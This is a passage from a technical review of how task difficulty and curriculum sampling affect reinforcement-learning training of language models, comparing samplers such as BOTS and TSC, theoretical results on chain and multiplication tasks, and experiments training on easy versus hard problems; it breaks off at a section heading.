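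The current model averaged 0.50 on these two tasks, compared with 0.25 for the weak reference model and 0.65 for the strong one, so μ = 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.625. The predicted pass rates are 0.925 for A and 0.25 for D, so A's mean rises slightly from 0.70 to 0.71 and D's from 0.10 to 0.12, although the model attempted neither task. If the model keeps improving, D's mean will move toward the middle until the sampler selects it.

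A separate estimate for each task works poorly if the sampler rarely visits the same task twice. In the experiments in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026), the average problem came up at most 0.21 times in a 250-step run. The paper's method, TSC, therefore sorts the pool into nine bins by how many of eight attempts the untrained model solved. For each bin, it estimates the standard deviation of rewards within a group of attempts at one problem, which is 0.5 if half the attempts succeed and 0 if all succeed or all fail. The estimate starts at 0.30, and the first group from a bin moves it about 22% of the way toward the observed value, so a group with a standard deviation of 0 lowers it to 0.23. TSC then uses Thompson sampling, which draws a random value for each bin based on its estimate and picks the bin with the highest value.

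### Why estimates go stale

Pass rates change as the model does, but the sampler updates a task's estimate only when it draws that task, so the tasks drawn least often have the oldest estimates. An estimate from only the latest group of rollouts is recent but noisy, since eight rollouts at a pass rate of 0.5 have a standard error of 0.18. Averaging over every draw, as CDAS does, reduces noise but gives early failures as much weight as recent successes.

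Zhou and colleagues measured the problem while training a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model. Two groups of eight rollouts from the same model already differed by 0.17 on average. Every existing estimation method they compared was off by more than 0.25, and the errors began to grow after about 40 steps.

Their correction reuses old rollouts but weights each one by how likely the current model is to write it. If the current model is twice as likely as the old one to produce a given text, that rollout has a weight of 2. The trainer limits the logarithm of each weight to between −4 and 4, and estimates the pass rate as

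*p̂* = Σ *wr* / Σ *w*

where *w* is a rollout's weight and *r* its reward. Suppose a task has two stored successes and two stored failures. If the current model is twice as likely to write each success and half as likely to write each failure, the estimate rises from 0.5 to 4/5, or 0.8. But if all the stored rollouts failed, the estimate is zero whatever the weights are. The correction can't detect that a previously unsolved task has become solvable.

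BOTS corrects stale estimates by discounting old counts and predicting results for tasks it didn't draw. Shen and colleagues tested both parts on mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and three random seeds. When old counts were discounted by 10% per step, the run reached uniform sampling's best average score in 72% as many steps. Runs that kept all old counts, or discarded them all, never reached that score. A run without predictions also never reached it, because early in training the sampler had no results for most tasks and drew tasks almost uniformly.

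### Why rules keep a minimum chance for every task

If a sampler weights each task by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the estimated pass rate, it will never again draw a task whose estimate is 0, and the estimate will never change. A task that the model sometimes solves can get an estimate of 0 by bad luck, and other tasks become solvable later in training. Koyluoglu cites a study of search agents in which about 20% of the queries went from zero-variance groups to mixed ones during training. The sampler also stops drawing tasks with an estimate of 1, so the estimate stays at 1 even if the model later starts failing them.

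The constant ε = 0.05 in *Single-stream Policy Optimization* prevents this by giving a task at either extreme one eleventh of the maximum weight. If half of the pool is at the extremes, these tasks together get roughly a tenth of the draws. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) instead reserves a share of the draws for uniform sampling.

Fatemi moves problems with a pass rate of 0 into an unsolved pool and those with a pass rate of 1 into a solved pool. Every ten steps, the trainer retests three unsolved problems and one solved problem, starting with those it tested longest ago, and returns a problem to the main pool if its results are mixed. At this rate, retesting 300 unsolved problems once each takes 1,000 steps. The trainer also draws one batch in eight at random from the main pool. Even so, more than 600 of the 1,000 training problems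 never came up in a 250-step run, because new problems started with a lower priority than those the model solved in three to five of eight rollouts.

A sampling rule can give every task some chance of being drawn and still almost never draw most of them. Under Zhou and colleagues' weights, a task with a pass rate of 0.2 gets about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ times the weight of one at 0.5, although they argue that the weights keep easy and hard tasks in training. TSC never removes a bin, and it slowly increases the uncertainty of bins it doesn't use, but in the main comparison below it almost never drew from the 34% of the pool that the untrained model had never solved.

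### Savings in steps and rollouts

Shen and colleagues compared BOTS with uniform sampling in three domains, using 16 rollouts per task. The table shows how many steps BOTS took to match the uniform run's best score, as a percentage of the uniform run's steps, and BOTS's own best score as a percentage of the uniform run's best.

| Model | Measure | Mathematics | Code | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
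| 1.5 billion parameters | Steps to match | 72% | 77% | 105% |
| | Best score | 105% | 103% | 100% |
| 7 billion parameters | Steps to match | 63% | 106% | 50% |
| | Best score | 104% | 100% | 100% |

BOTS matched the uniform run sooner in four of the six cases, but its best score was never more than 5% higher. For the larger model on logic, it matched the uniform run in half as many steps but did not improve the best score.

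Shi and colleagues also found that AdaRFT reduced the number of training steps needed with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that learns to predict rewards instead of comparing rollouts within a group. Ordinary PPO needed 27% to 72% more steps to match AdaRFT's score partway through training. In Fatemi's small test, with a 7-billion-parameter model and 8,000 rollouts, prioritized sampling took an early lead on two mathematics benchmarks. In longer runs, its performance fluctuated and appeared to level off. Fatemi did not repeat the experiment with other seeds and presents the result as a proof of concept.

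Koyluoglu found the opposite on mathematics. Uniform sampling reached 40.5% accuracy with 4,000 rollouts, while TSC needed 8,000. The two methods needed equal budgets to reach 41.0% and 41.5%, and only TSC exceeded 42%. Tuning is one possible reason for the disagreement. Koyluoglu tried ten ways of dividing rollouts between problems and tuned each method's learning rate separately for each one, using 168 runs in total. With eight problems per step and eight rollouts per problem, TSC's best learning rate was eight times that of uniform sampling, so comparing the methods at a single shared rate can make either one look slow.

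These figures also exclude the compute used to measure difficulty. Sorting Koyluoglu's pool took 303,760 rollouts, 19 times as many as a 16,000-rollout training run. AdaRFT's scores took 128 attempts per problem, although Shi and colleagues found that 64 would have given nearly the same scores. A developer who trains many models on one pool can reuse the scores, and some datasets come with pass rates. For a single short run on a new pool, measuring difficulty could take far more compute than it saves.

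TSC did save training rollouts on two other tasks. On Python programming problems, it matched uniform sampling's best accuracy with 63% of the rollouts and finished 1.3 points higher (71.9% against 70.6%, two seeds each). In the other task, an agent searches financial documents and writes reports, which a judge scores against a list of criteria. TSC nearly matched uniform sampling's final score there with 45% of the rollouts, but did not improve with further training (one run per method). Because reports could earn partial credit, only 1.1% of groups on this task had zero variance.

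### Gains in final accuracy

The next table compares accuracy at equal numbers of training steps. The first four rows are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, and the last three use 500 held-out problems. The first two rules and the uniform sampling they are compared with each used about 900,000 rollouts. The "fixed bias" rule uses the same nine bins as TSC, leaves out problems that the untrained model always or never solved, and gives more weight to the harder problems among the rest.

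| Rule | Model and training problems | Uniform | With the rule | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, 1 − *s* | Qwen2.5-7B, 7,500 | 44.09 | 44.66 | +0.57 |
| CDAS | Qwen2.5-7B, 7,500 | 44.09 | 45.89 | +1.80 |
| AdaRFT, mostly hard pool | Qwen2.5-7B, 10,000 | 44.17 | 46.83 | +2.66 |
| AdaRFT, mostly easy pool | Qwen2.5-7B, 10,000 | 45.07 | 45.94 | +0.87 |
| Fixed bias, 250 steps | Qwen3-1.7B, 37,970 | 40.24 | 41.57 | +1.33 |
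| TSC, 250 steps | Qwen3-1.7B, 37,970 | 40.24 | 42.25 | +2.01 |
| TSC, average over steps 600–1,000 | Qwen3-1.7B, 37,970 | 40.52 | 41.85 | +1.33 |

The gains are small, and some are within the noise. Shi and colleagues consider fluctuations of one point in either direction typical between evaluations, and Kong and colleagues report no spread across seeds. Koyluoglu used two seeds, and single runs had a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The comparison with eight problems and eight rollouts per step is also one of the two most favourable to TSC. Across all ten configurations, TSC gained an average of 0.64 points over uniform sampling and did better in seven. Uniform sampling did better in three of the four configurations with four problems per step. TSC's gain also fell from 2.01 points to 0.48 when Koyluoglu doubled the size of the adapter, the small set of added weights that these runs train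 instead of the full model.

Zhou and colleagues are more sceptical that selecting tasks by difficulty improves final accuracy. On the MATH-500 benchmark, uniform sampling reached 67.4%, while six ways of selecting tasks with an estimated pass rate of 0.5 reached between 67.9% and 69.8%. Two of the six tied for the best score, one using their own, more accurate estimates and the other asking the model itself to judge difficulty. The full DARE method reached 72.6%, but it also changes the rewards and group sizes and gives the model hints on hard problems, so the extra gain doesn't come from sampling alone.

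The fixed-bias result is the most useful for judging the claim about hard tasks. Koyluoglu also tested a filter that removed the same two extremes and then drew the remaining problems uniformly. It scored 41.22%, so the bias toward harder problems added only 0.35 points, well within the noise. Most of the fixed-bias rule's improvement over uniform sampling came from leaving out the extremes. TSC did better still by concentrating on the middle, taking 89% of its draws from problems that the untrained model solved three to five times out of eight. The failure-rate rule, which favours unsolved problems, had the smallest gain in the table.

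Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether it is enough to remove only the easy or only the hard problems. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics with 16 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem, and replaced any group of rollouts whose pass rate fell outside a chosen range. Averaged over five benchmarks, ordinary GRPO scored 26.3%. Removing both easy and hard problems gave 27.3% to 30.1%, depending on the thresholds, while removing only one kind gave 23.8% to 25.9%.

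The advantage of two-sided filtering fits the theory, but the poor results of one-sided filtering are harder to explain. Replacing only the groups in which every rollout failed should leave more mixed groups in the batch, yet that run also did worse than ordinary GRPO. Part of the difference may be due to chance, since the average includes a competition benchmark on which a single problem is worth 3.3 points. With moderate thresholds, Bae and colleagues exceeded ordinary GRPO's best validation reward in less training time, even though they discarded some rollouts, but a very narrow range made training slower overall.

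TSC avoids most of that waste, but this doesn't explain its gains. Across configurations, Koyluoglu found no correlation between the share of zero-variance groups TSC removed and the improvement in accuracy. With 32 problems and four rollouts each, TSC removed 57% of these groups and accuracy rose by 2.1 points, while with four problems and 32 rollouts each, it removed 96% and accuracy rose by 0.9. The variety of difficulties within a step predicted the gain much better (a correlation of 0.88). But when Koyluoglu increased that variety directly, accuracy rose much less than expected from the correlation, so the cause of the gains remains unclear.

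Models trained with TSC were also more reliable than those trained with uniform sampling, but they did not solve a wider range of problems. Averaged over the ten configurations, the share of held-out problems solved in all 16 attempts was 15.1% with TSC and 14.2% with uniform sampling. The share solved at least once was 75.0% with TSC and 75.5% with uniform sampling. With either method, the trained model solved about 36 problems that the untrained model had failed in all 16 attempts, but two runs of the same method differed by about 32 such problems, so most of these changes were due to chance.

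## Why hard tasks may be unlearnable without easier ones

The sampling rules in the previous section all drew at least some tasks that the model could already solve part of the time. A run restricted to hard tasks may contain none. The problem is worst for long tasks, because the probabilities of getting each step right multiply. A model that gets each of ten steps right with probability 0.6 completes the task 0.6% of the time. Raising the probability to 0.9 per step raises the completion rate to 35%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses this multiplication to explain why hard tasks are hard. Among tasks that the base models had failed in all 128 attempts, reinforcement learning raised 22.6% to a pass rate of at least one in eight. If a model can improve at the individual steps by training on shorter tasks, it may become able to solve long ones. Several theories and small experiments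 suggest that without the shorter tasks, the model never learns the long ones or takes impractically long to do so.

### Graphs on which every rollout fails

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied the extreme case, in which the model never succeeds. Their task uses a star-shaped graph, with several paths leading out from a central node. The model receives a scrambled list of connections and must write out the path from the centre to a given endpoint. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, never succeeded on graphs with ten paths of ten nodes each.

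When the model trained only on these graphs, its success rate stayed at zero with a variant of GRPO and with three methods meant for sparse rewards. Two of the three score intermediate steps by running extra rollouts from them, but if those rollouts all fail, every step gets the same score. Prakash and Buvanesh also let stronger models run the extra rollouts. This produced a training signal, but the model being trained often ended up repeating characters.

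When half of the training graphs had five paths of five nodes, the same GRPO variant also learned to solve the ten-by-ten graphs. The smaller graphs accounted for most of this success, since a model trained only on them solved about 65% of the ten-by-ten graphs, compared with about 85% for a model trained on the mixture.

Very easy graphs did not help. The model learned to look up the answer in the list when paths had only two nodes, and to try two branches and then commit to an answer when there were only two paths. In both cases the training reward stuck near 0.5 because the model solved only the easy half of the data. An equal mixture of all four kinds of graph did work, so a developer may not need to know in advance which easier tasks help. The experiments cover one model and one type of puzzle, and Prakash and Buvanesh leave open whether the result extends to mathematics or code.

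### Chains on which half the rollouts succeed

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander et al., 2026) proves that hard examples can be useless for training even when about half of the rollouts earn a reward. In the paper's task, the input lists the links of two separate chains of *n* vertices each, in any order, followed by a starting vertex. The model writes one vertex after another until it reaches the end of either chain, and it earns a reward of 1 if that chain contains the starting vertex. If the chains are 4→7→2→5 and 1→8→3→6 and the start is 7, the direct solution is to write 2 and then 5.

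An example is simple if its start lies close to the end of its chain. The *s*-simplicity mass of a training distribution is the probability that the start is at most *s* steps from the end. Suppose that this mass is *c* for some fixed distance *s*, and that all other examples start farther away than a fixed fraction of the chain length. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that after a training time of

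*t* = O(*n*² / (*c* ε²))

every step the model takes is a step forward along the chain with probability at least 1 − ε. This holds for any starting vertex, including distances that never occurred in training. For a whole path of *n* steps to be reliable, ε must shrink roughly as 1/*n*, which raises the bound to the order of *n*⁴, still a polynomial. The ban on intermediate distances is probably an artefact of the proof, since training also worked in experiments that included them.

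The second theorem covers training distributions with no simple examples, in which every start is at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end. The model's rollouts then stay almost as they were before training for as long as

*t* < ε² *e*^(κ*n*)

where κ is a positive constant that doesn't depend on *n*. "Almost" means that the probability of any set of rollouts has changed by less than ε.

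The polynomial bound is proportional to 1/*c*, so cutting the share of simple examples from 80% to 20%, about what WebGym's mix does to easy tasks, would make the bound four times as large. Cutting the share to zero makes the required time exponential. In this setting, sampling can therefore strongly favor hard examples and still keep training time polynomial, as long as some simple examples remain.

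Both proofs treat a rollout as a random walk. Vertex labels carry no information, so a few probabilities describe the model: how often it steps forward, steps backward or switches to the other chain. Ran-Milo and colleagues single out long jumps, which change the distance to the end by two or more. After a long jump, the walk is equally likely to finish on either chain. The chance of success is therefore

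P(success) = (1 − *h*) *S* + *h*/2

where *h* is the probability of at least one long jump and *S* is the chance of success without one.

A simplified example shows why distance matters. Suppose that every step is either a correct step forward or, 10% of the time, a long jump, after which the walk succeeds half the time. From three steps away, the walk avoids jumps with probability 0.9³ = 0.73, so it succeeds 86.5% of the time. If an update lowers the jump rate to 9%, success rises by 1.2 percentage points. From 100 steps away, a jump is almost certain at either rate, and the same update raises success only from 50.001% to 50.004%. The gain is more than 400 times as large on the short example. With enough short examples, training makes forward steps more likely and the other two kinds of step less likely. Because the same rule applies at every vertex, the model can then succeed from any distance.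 With long examples alone, the gradient shrinks exponentially as the chains grow.

The long examples have a pass rate near 0.5, which is ideal for learning under the logistic model earlier in this report. A sampler that targets this rate, such as BOTS, would therefore pick these examples. The pass rate is misleading because most successes are lucky guesses that don't depend on how well the model follows the chain. Larger groups of rollouts wouldn't help, since the theorem already assumes exact gradients, as if every update used unlimited rollouts.

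The theorems rest on strong simplifications. The model is a Transformer with a single attention layer and no softmax. Training changes only the attention matrix, in continuous time, from a starting point that treats all vertices alike. The model can output only vertices and cannot repeat the previous one. It also starts with a weak preference for the right direction (a first step forward is more likely than a step backward by a fixed margin) and at least a fixed chance of switching chains. This last condition limits the negative result, because a model that rarely switched chains at the outset could learn something from long examples too.

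Ran-Milo and colleagues dropped most of these simplifications in small experiments, using sampled rollouts and training the whole layer from small random values. On chains of five vertices, accuracy on the longest examples was higher when the training data included more short ones. On chains of twelve, a model trained only on examples of up to four steps solved every test example of up to eleven steps, so hard examples were not needed in the toy task.

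### The same test with language models

For language models, Ran-Milo and colleagues used puzzles made of scrambled equations in which every variable is 0 or 1. A small example is to find *x*₃ given *x*₁ = 1, *x*₂ = *x*₁ + 1 and *x*₃ = *x*₁ + *x*₂, all modulo 2. The study's puzzles have 15 variables, and a puzzle's level depends on the longest chain of dependencies between a given value and the target, which has 14 links at the hardest level, 15. The researchers trained two models of about 3 billion parameters with GRPO for 800 steps, then tested them on 1,000 of the hardest puzzles.

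| Levels in training | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Only level 15 | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| All levels up to 15, equally | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| All levels up to 10, equally | 91.6% | 98.6% |
| Levels 5, 10 and 15 | 96.8% | – |
| Levels 13, 14 and 15 | 52.9% | – |

Guessing gives 50%, so training on the hardest level alone taught the models little or nothing measurable on the test. Models trained on the full mixture saw only about a fourteenth as many of the hardest puzzles, yet learned to solve nearly all of them. Models trained on the mixture that stopped at level 10 did almost as well, although they saw no puzzles from the test level during training.

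The last two rows test whether a mixture helps simply because it contains more kinds of puzzle. Ran-Milo and colleagues compared two mixtures with three levels each, the same share of level-15 puzzles and the same training budget. Only the one with easier levels worked. A similar control gave a less extreme result with a much smaller model, which had seen worked solutions of up to ten operations before reinforcement learning. When trained on problems of 10, 13, 17 and 20 operations, the model solved 80% of the 20-operation problems at least once in 128 attempts, compared with 48% when trained on problems of 17, 18, 19 and 20 operations. The "simple" problems here had ten operations, so what counts as simple depends on what the model can already do.

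Training a language model only on very simple puzzles also failed to carry over to the hardest level. This matches what Prakash and Buvanesh found with two-node paths but differs from the chain task, where four-step examples were enough. To help with hard tasks, easy tasks have to be hard enough to require the same method.

Training on hard examples alone probably works unusually badly for these puzzles because their answers are 0 or 1. Half of all guesses earn the full reward, so lucky guesses far outnumber the occasional rollouts that succeed by correct reasoning. If the answer were a number that is hard to guess, a rare success would be much better evidence of correct reasoning.

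### Short problems that unlock longer ones

In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained models to multiply two *N*-digit numbers. When trained on a single length, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct passed 90% accuracy within 100 steps on three or four digits, but its accuracy on five digits stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps. The larger Qwen3-4B-Base learned four, five and six digits without training on shorter problems, and generalized to lengths of up to nine digits. Only the smaller model therefore needed easier problems to learn five-digit multiplication.

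When Huang and colleagues trained the smaller model on all lengths from three to nine digits at once, accuracy on each length began to climb shortly after accuracy on the previous one had improved, and the model reached some accuracy even on nine-digit problems. They call this an implicit curriculum because the order emerges even though every batch draws all lengths with equal probability. When they trained the model on only three, six and nine digits, accuracy on six-digit problems stalled for a long time and accuracy on nine-digit problems stayed at zero. A shortage of hard examples can't explain the failure, because nine-digit problems made up a third of this mix but only a seventh of the full one.

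The larger model showed the same contrast between a mix of 4, 6 and 10 digits and a mix of 4, 10 and 18 digits. This comparison is weaker evidence about gaps, because the hardest level in the second mix is also much harder.

Huang and colleagues derive both patterns from a simplified task. The model receives a starting state and a list of *L* instructions, each of which changes the state, and must report the final state. One part of the network already carries out any single instruction correctly, and the attention layer must learn which instruction to read at each step. Reinforcement learning provably succeeds for lists up to a critical length. For lists more than twice that long, the initial gradient is exponentially small in *L*. Supervised training on the correct intermediate states avoids this problem, so the obstacle is the sparse reward, not the network.

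Let Δ be the gap between the probability of the correct next state and that of an unrelated one. The pass rate is then roughly Δᴸ, and the gradient is approximately proportional to

Δᴸ (1 − Δ)

| Δ | *L* = 5 | *L* = 10 | *L* = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.0005 | 5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 0.9 | 0.059 | 0.035 | 0.0015 |
| 0.99 | 0.0095 | 0.0090 | 0.0067 |

When Δ is 0.5, the model learns only from the shorter lists. Training on them raises Δ, and by the time it reaches 0.9, the gradient from 40-step lists is more than a billion times larger.

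Gaps between list lengths matter because Δ is lower on longer lists, where more instructions share the attention. If the right instruction gets 40 times the weight of each of the others, it receives 91% of the attention in a list of 5, 74% in a list of 15 and 48% in a list of 45. When each length is a moderate multiple of the previous one, the longer lists start to provide a gradient while the shorter ones still do. When the jump is large, the model almost always succeeds on the shorter lists well before its attention is sharp enough for the longer ones, so the shorter lists provide very little gradient to sharpen it further. The reward on the longer lists stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly. The length of this plateau is polynomial in the number of states, rather than exponential as in the two-chain theorem, so a gap delays learning but doesn't rule it out.

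During such a plateau, the model makes useful progress only by training on tasks it has already mastered. A sampler that dropped tasks once their pass rate reached 99% would remove the only signal that eventually lets the model learn the next level. GRPO with small groups loses much of that signal anyway, because rewards have zero variance in nearly all groups on mastered tasks.

A small attention model trained on a version of this task behaved as predicted. It learned lists of 5 instructions when trained only on that length, but made almost no progress when trained only on lists of 15 or only on lists of 45. When it trained on all three lengths together, progress on each length led to progress on the next. When it trained on a mix of 5 and 35, performance on the longer lists stayed near zero throughout. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) proves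 a related result, that curricula that raise the difficulty in steps reduce the number of samples needed from exponential to polynomial.

### When the easier tasks are the wrong ones

In all of these tasks, the easy examples are smaller versions of the hard ones. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested easier tasks that differ in kind from the target. In its puzzles, based on the game Manufactoria, the model uses a language invented for the study to write programs that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. In the target family, the program must accept a tape if it contains a given sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts, and ordinary GRPO with a pass/fail reward made no progress.

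Sun and colleagues then trained the model on three basic families, one of two intermediate families, and the target, in that order. The two intermediate families were about equally difficult, judged by the average scores of four language models. The model mastered the target almost completely after training on the family that requires programs that match a pattern of colours. Its pass rate on the target stayed low after training on the other family, which requires programs that read the colours as a binary number and compare it with a threshold. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to structure, since the pattern-matching family and the target both involve finding patterns in a sequence. A sampler that uses only pass rates could not distinguish between the two intermediate families.

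They conclude that not every hard problem in a large mixed pool has a natural progression of easier problems leading up to it. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that one plausible stepping stone failed where another worked. It doesn't show that any problem lacks a stepping stone, but for many problems a developer may not know how to find one.

Partial credit can sometimes replace easier tasks. On a family of tasks that the model had never solved, Sun and colleagues first rewarded it for the share of test cases its program passed, then switched back to pass/fail after a short phase. The rate of full solutions stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then jumped to nearly 100%. On another family, which asks for programs that add colours to the front of the tape, partial credit rose a little and levelled off, and the model never produced a full solution.

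### How far real task pools resemble these

WebGym's cut-down tasks, such as the smaller versions of the concert task, match the theory most closely because they involve parts of the same work and leave no large gap in difficulty. But practice on them won't remove a different kind of obstacle, such as a menu the agent cannot operate.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their problems differ only in length, while real hard problems may need rarer skills, occur in unfamiliar contexts, or require planning and search. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separately varied the depth of the proof and the range of logical operators in logic puzzles. The number of training steps needed to reach 90% accuracy grew as a power of depth. With only "if–then" rules, doubling the depth roughly doubled the number of steps (an exponent of 1.05), but with the full set of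 operators it multiplied the number by about six (an exponent of 2.60). Two pools of problems with the same spread of lengths can therefore take very different amounts of training.

In these theories, learning also transfers almost automatically from short tasks to long ones, because a few shared quantities, such as the probability of a forward step, determine success at every length. The theories therefore cannot represent ray interference, in which training keeps improving tasks that already earn reward while others stall. Ray interference is an argument against adding easy tasks.

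Most real task pools also lack the sharp divide between solvable and hopeless tasks. If "hard" means a pass rate of 0.1, and the successes come from sound reasoning, hard tasks can serve the same role as short examples in the theory. The results above therefore support keeping tasks that the model can learn from, which need not be tasks it solves 90% of the time. They are also compatible with a bias toward hard tasks. Sun and colleagues point out that a breakthrough on a hard family of tasks can take hundreds of training steps, and that any one hard problem comes up too rarely in a large mixed pool for this to happen.

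*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) finds that, on real mathematics benchmarks, ordinary training lets a model solve some problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts. The paper doesn't isolate how much easier problems contributed to these gains, and some problems that had become solvable after two passes through the training data were unsolved again after twenty.

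## Experiments that train on one difficulty level at a time

Several research groups have split an ordinary mathematics or code dataset by difficulty and trained a separate copy of the same model on each part. This directly tests how much a model learns from hard problems alone. Their conclusions range from "hard examples are all you need" to advice to leave out the hardest problems.

### The hardest tenth of a dataset

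Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, asked which 10% of a dataset a developer should label when labelling all of it costs too much. They used GSM8K, a set of 7,473 grade-school word problems, and a puzzle in which the model tracks seven objects through a series of swaps. The untrained model tried each word problem five times and each puzzle ten times. Pikus and colleagues then trained it, in separate runs, on the 10% with the lowest pass rates, the 10% with the highest, 10% from around the median, or a random 10%. Each run had 1,000 steps, with one problem and eight rollouts per step. The table shows the gain in accuracy on GSM8K's test problems, in percentage points.

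| Training problems | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | Phi-4 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest tenth | 3.5 | 8.3 | 14.9 | 36.5 |
| Middle tenth | 26.7 | 24.3 | 28.5 | 39.4 |
| Random tenth | 29.5 | 34.9 | 36.2 | 39.4 |
| Hardest tenth | 34.2 | 39.4 | 37.3 | 40.3 |

Pikus and colleagues summarize their results as gains of up to 47% from hard problems and 3–15% from easy ones, although the largest gain in their tables is 40.3 points. Hard problems did much better than easy ones for three of the four models. But for a developer who would otherwise sample uniformly, the relevant comparison is with the random tenth, which hard problems beat by only 1.0 to 4.7 points. The advantage was larger on the swap puzzles (4 to 15 points), but a tenth of that training set is just 12 puzzles.

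Pikus and colleagues attribute these results to the share of steps with a mixed group, since only those steps give GRPO a reward signal. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, this share was 34% with hard problems, 19% with random ones and 4% with easy ones. The easy run therefore had about 37 useful updates and the hard run about 340. Llama-3.1-8B, which started much weaker at these problems, had about 210 useful updates on its easiest tenth and 550 on its hardest. Its two runs ended less than four points apart. This suggests that training on easy problems worked badly for the other models mainly because those problems rarely produced a signal, and less because the signal was worse.

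The size of the gains is also a reason for some caution. A model that gains 39 points must have started at 61% or lower, which is poor for a recent 14-billion-parameter model on grade-school arithmetic. Pikus and colleagues trained versions compressed to four bits per weight, and part of the improvement may have come from learning to finish and format answers.

A second experiment split 1,000 GSM8K problems at a pass rate of 25%. The harder group had 343 to 409 problems, depending on the model. Training on that group alone gave higher final accuracy than training on all 1,000 problems: 92% versus 85% for Phi-4, 84% versus 77% for Qwen3-4B, and 86% versus 85% for Qwen3-8B. The results were less consistent on the swap puzzles, where Qwen3-8B did slightly better with the full set than with the 13 hard puzzles alone.

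Pikus and colleagues also report that Qwen3-4B improved on AIME 2025, a much more difficult competition, only when trained on hard problems. Of the test's 15 questions, the untrained model solved five within eight attempts, and the model trained on hard problems solved six.

### Slow progress on hard problems, and hints that speed it up

In *QuestA*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared easy and hard problems in much larger runs. From 220,000 mathematics problems, they kept the 26,000 that a weaker model solved at most once in eight attempts. They then sorted these by how many times Nemotron-1.5B, the model they meant to train, solved each one in eight attempts. It solved about a quarter of them every time. They trained one copy of the model on about 4,000 easy problems (seven or eight successes) and another on about 4,000 hard ones (at most one success), each for 1,000 steps.

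After easy-only training, the model had a lower pass@k than the untrained model when *k* was large. Li and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, with the model assigning more probability to solutions it could already produce and exploring fewer alternatives. Hard-only training raised pass@k, but accuracy increased far more slowly because rewards were rare.

The QuestA method makes hard problems easier by adding the first part of a written solution to the prompt. Suppose a solution has two halves and the model gets each half right with probability 0.01. It will solve the whole problem about once in 10,000 attempts, or about once in 100 if the prompt supplies the first half. Showing half of the solution cut the number of problems that Nemotron-1.5B failed in all eight attempts from 3,812 to 143. Showing a quarter cut it only to 3,155.

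In the main run, the model received half of each solution as a hint for 100 steps, then a quarter for another 1,900. At each stage, Li and colleagues trained only on problems that the model solved in at most four of eight attempts with the hint. They tested every model without hints, and the table gives average single-attempt accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Hints during training | Steps | Accuracy |
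|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 53.1 |
| None | 2,000 | 60.4 |
| Half of the solution throughout | 2,000 | 60.3 |
| Half, then a quarter | 1,100 | 61.1 |
| Half, then a quarter | 2,000 | 63.3 |

When the hints shrank during training, the model needed about half as many steps to match the run without hints. Hints fixed at half of the solution gave no better result than no hints, so the benefit seems to depend on making the model produce more of the solution itself as training goes on. The method requires a correct written solution for every problem, which many task pools lack.

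The run without hints used the same difficult problems in their original form and still gained 7.3 points in single-attempt accuracy, so a model can learn a good deal from hard problems if the run is long enough. However, the run's pass@k gains shrank as *k* grew. Li and colleagues suggest that the hardest problems stayed unlearned and that training concentrated on those that had become easier. If they are right, a run that starts with only hard problems doesn't necessarily keep training on hard ones.

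### Fewer easy problems in code datasets

The evidence for code is less direct. In *Scaling Data Difficulty*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2026) built MicroCoder, a set of 13,300 competitive programming problems chosen to be recent and difficult. They had GPT-4o rate each problem from 1 to 5 on five aspects, with most of the weight on algorithmic thinking and difficulty of implementation, instead of measuring pass rates on the whole pool. They set the boundaries between easy, medium and hard by comparing the ratings with the results of four attempts per problem by a 4-billion-parameter model. In a test of the method, removing everything rated below 2.5 discarded about 30% of the problems and roughly halved the share of easy ones.

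A 4-billion-parameter model trained on MicroCoder with DAPO reached 40.7% on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems newer than the model's training data. The same model reached 36.3% when trained on DeepCoder, an existing dataset of similar size. MicroCoder also has newer problems from different sources, so difficulty may explain only part of the difference.

A cleaner test applied the difficulty filter to two existing datasets. The table shows the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model on LiveCodeBench's easy, medium and hard problems.

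| Training data | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OlympicCoder | 84.9 | 27.9 | 5.0 | 31.4 |
| OlympicCoder, filtered | 81.4 | 30.8 | 8.7 | 33.1 |
| KodCode | 80.8 | 26.9 | 4.1 | 29.7 |
| KodCode, filtered | 81.4 | 29.3 | 5.9 | 31.4 |

Filtering raised overall accuracy by 1.7 points on both datasets, and the gains came from medium and hard problems. With OlympicCoder, accuracy on easy problems fell by 3.5 points. The filter leaves many easy problems in the data, so these results support a moderate shift toward hard problems but provide little evidence about training without easy ones. MicroCoder's lead over DeepCoder was 2.3 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, 4.4 for 4 billion and 2.6 for 14 billion. These figures don't support Li and colleagues' conclusion that the benefit of MicroCoder grows with model size.

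### Problems with no success in eight attempts

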